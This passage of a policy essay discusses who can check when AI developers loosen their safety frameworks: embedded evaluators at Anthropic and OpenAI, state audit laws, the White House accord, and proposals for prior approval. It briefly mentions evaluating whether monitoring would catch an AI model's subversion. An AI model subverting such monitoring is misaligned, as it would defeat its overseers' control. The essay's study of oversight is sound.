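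The US government has asked AI developers for early access to models, but not to revisions of their safety policies. Under a June 2026 executive order, the government asks for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The arrangement is voluntary and focuses on cybersecurity. Officials could test a model without learning that its developer had just relaxed the rules for releasing it.

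Embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, might hear about a revision before any regulator. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment. In October, Anthropic gave company hardware, office space and access to internal systems to six people from the nonprofit METR, but withheld customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing what they cover.

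UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors at the largest banks. The comparison is only partly right, because a bank inspector works for a regulator that can order the bank to act, whereas METR can only publish. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR criticized a staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. The objection was substantial, but METR could not make Anthropic withdraw the report or delay a model.

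OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. On November 16 it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, one on training incentives and one covering evaluations, internal use and whether monitoring would detect subversion. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. If OpenAI revised its framework after the four months, Apollo might no longer be there to receive the notice.

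Developers could still use embedded evaluators for a weak version of the notify-first tier without a new law. A developer would give the evaluator 30 days' notice before loosening its safety policy and let the evaluator publish an opinion before the change took effect. The board would have to answer that opinion publicly. The company could still go ahead over the evaluator's objections, but critics would see the new text before it took effect.

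### Report-later: who would inspect the records

A company that reports changes afterwards must keep records of what changed and why, and someone must have the right to read them. Illinois law provides for both. It is the first in the United States to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that auditors must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in AI safety.

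The Senate's bill is more detailed. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor may read unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

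According to DLA Piper (2026), the audit covers the part of the law on safety frameworks. In the Senate's bill, that part includes the same duty to publish material changes as California's law. An auditor could therefore ask why a developer treated a revision as immaterial, which nobody outside the company routinely does now. But the auditor checks compliance with a framework the developer wrote, so a developer that cannot meet a promise could delete it, publish a reason and pass the next audit more easily. To prevent this, the auditor would have to compare the current framework with an approved baseline as well as with the company's conduct.

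California, by contrast, regulates the auditors without requiring developers to hire them. Under SB 813, signed in September 2026, a state agency has until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. It must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for instance over a conflict of interest. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the law, developers don't have to use one of these organizations to operate in California. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the law counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

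A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, auditors must register before selling or conducting certain AI audits. The state can remove an auditor for violations and refer the case to the attorney general. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to be hired later may still hesitate to write a harsh report.

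Companies will hire auditors sooner under the White House accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026, and agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported on December 3 that the companies had agreed to hire the external auditor by December 31. They aim to have their board committees review compliance by January 31, 2027.

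The accord is voluntary and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single way of testing. One company's auditor might compare every version of the framework, while another's might look only at whether the monitoring software works.

Other business with a developer can also compromise an auditor's independence. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Their position is sound because an auditor can more easily give up one audit fee than risk a much larger partnership.

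Employees are another check, as they were in the Endovascular case. The Illinois bill protects staff who work on serious safety incidents if they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger. It also requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee might reveal a change that the company left out of the records it showed the auditor.

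### What each body can stop

| Body | State in December 2026 | What it can stop | What it can only observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| US licensing body | Proposed | Whatever Congress allowed it to | – |
| EU AI Office and Commission | Enforcing since August 2026 | Sale of a model in the EU | Changes to a framework |
| Illinois auditors | Start in January 2028 | Nothing | Compliance with the framework and the law |
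| California verification organizations | Criteria due by January 2028 | Nothing | What a developer hires them to assess |
| Embedded evaluators | At Anthropic and OpenAI | Nothing | Internal practices, within the agreed access |
| Accord auditors | Due by December 31, 2026 | Nothing | Whether internal controls work |
| Company boards and trusts | In place | Some changes and releases | Decisions on which they are only consulted |

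Suppose a developer drops its promise to test models before using them internally, and confirms and applies the new text on March 1, 2028. An embedded evaluator might have heard about the plan in February and objected, but could not have blocked it. The AI Office would get the text by March 8 if the developer has signed the EU Code. The public might not see it until March 31, the deadline under state law. An Illinois auditor reviewing all of 2028 might report in February 2029, and the public might see the redacted report that March. By then the company could have been using untested models for a year, and no one would have had the power to make it wait.

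### A framework is a promise, not a product

Critics of the comparison with FDA can point out that a changed tablet can be measured against the old one, whereas a framework describes what a company intends to do. Many frameworks are vague. Stelling and colleagues found that every company they assessed scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and that phrases such as "as appropriate" limit what regulators can verify.

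But drug approvals also regulate conduct. They set how long a company mixes a powder and which tests it runs, and FDA enforces those steps because inspectors can check them. An AI safety framework could likewise have a core of commitments that outsiders can check. Stelling and colleagues' criteria pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable level of protection that must then apply. For example, if a model completes half the tasks in a hacking test, a framework might require the developer's monitoring to catch at least 95 of 100 simulated attacks. Lowering the requirement from 95 to 90 would plainly loosen it.

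The critics are still partly right. A drug's specifications rest on trials in patients, but no trial has shown that catching 95 percent of simulated attacks keeps the risk of a catastrophe low. A reviewer could see that the developer had weakened its promise without knowing how much more dangerous its models had become. That is enough information to require notice, but deciding whether to approve the change would take a judgment about risk that experts might dispute.

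### Review would be too slow

Developers revise their frameworks much faster than most regulators work. Four of the Anthropic changes sorted earlier, all made within a period of under 20 months, would have needed prior approval, and the disputed clarifications of April and July 2026 might have added two more. If each of the four reviews had taken four months, as the FDA allows for major manufacturing changes, Anthropic would have spent 16 months waiting. A 60-day limit would have cut that to about eight months.

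The company could keep working while it waited for approval, because the old rule would stay in force, though following that rule would sometimes be a burden. In May 2025, Anthropic would have had to protect its model against a wider group of insiders or hold the model back until a reviewer accepted the narrower standard. The tier is meant to impose this burden, because it gives the company a reason to make its case well. A developer that can foresee a change could also ask for approval of a change protocol before it needs to make the change.

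A shortage of qualified reviewers is a harder problem. Anthropic has argued that broader outside review is not yet feasible because there are no well-established organizations to do it. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such organizations by committing to work with them. METR's and Apollo's new roles have weakened Anthropic's argument since February, but teams of six people could not review every developer's revisions within 60 days. A prior-approval tier would therefore have to start with very few clauses, such as promises not to release a model that fails a test.

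### Developers would promise less at the start

If a company needs permission to withdraw a promise, it has a reason not to make it. Burdensome commitments can also distort a company's judgment. According to Williams and Freund, if Anthropic had kept its pause pledge and relied on the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot.

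This is the most serious objection, because a rule that only prevented loosening would most restrict the companies that had promised the most. If a regulator used today's frameworks as baselines, Anthropic would need permission for any substantial loosening, while Cohere, which scored lowest in Stelling and colleagues' study, could keep its much weaker framework without permission. The next company to write a framework would therefore probably model it on Cohere's.

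FDA avoids this problem by refusing to approve an application that leaves out something important. An AI regulator would need a similar power, which it could use to set minimum commitments for every large developer. Illinois and California already list the topics a framework must cover, but they let developers decide how much to promise on each. A regulator could base a stricter minimum on practices that at least one company has already adopted.

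A developer could also label a new promise as a trial with a stated end date. The promise would lapse on that date, and this would not count as a loosening. This would leave room for experiments, such as a new kind of safety test that might prove useless. The developer would have to set the end date when making the promise, because otherwise it could later call any inconvenient commitment a trial. A trial could not replace any part of the required minimum.

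Without a minimum standard for frameworks, requiring prior approval for changes could make them worse by giving developers a reason to keep them vague. Until a regulator can set that standard, it would be safer to require advance notice and a public explanation when a developer loosens a commitment. Developers would have less reason to avoid making commitments because they could revise them more easily than under prior approval.
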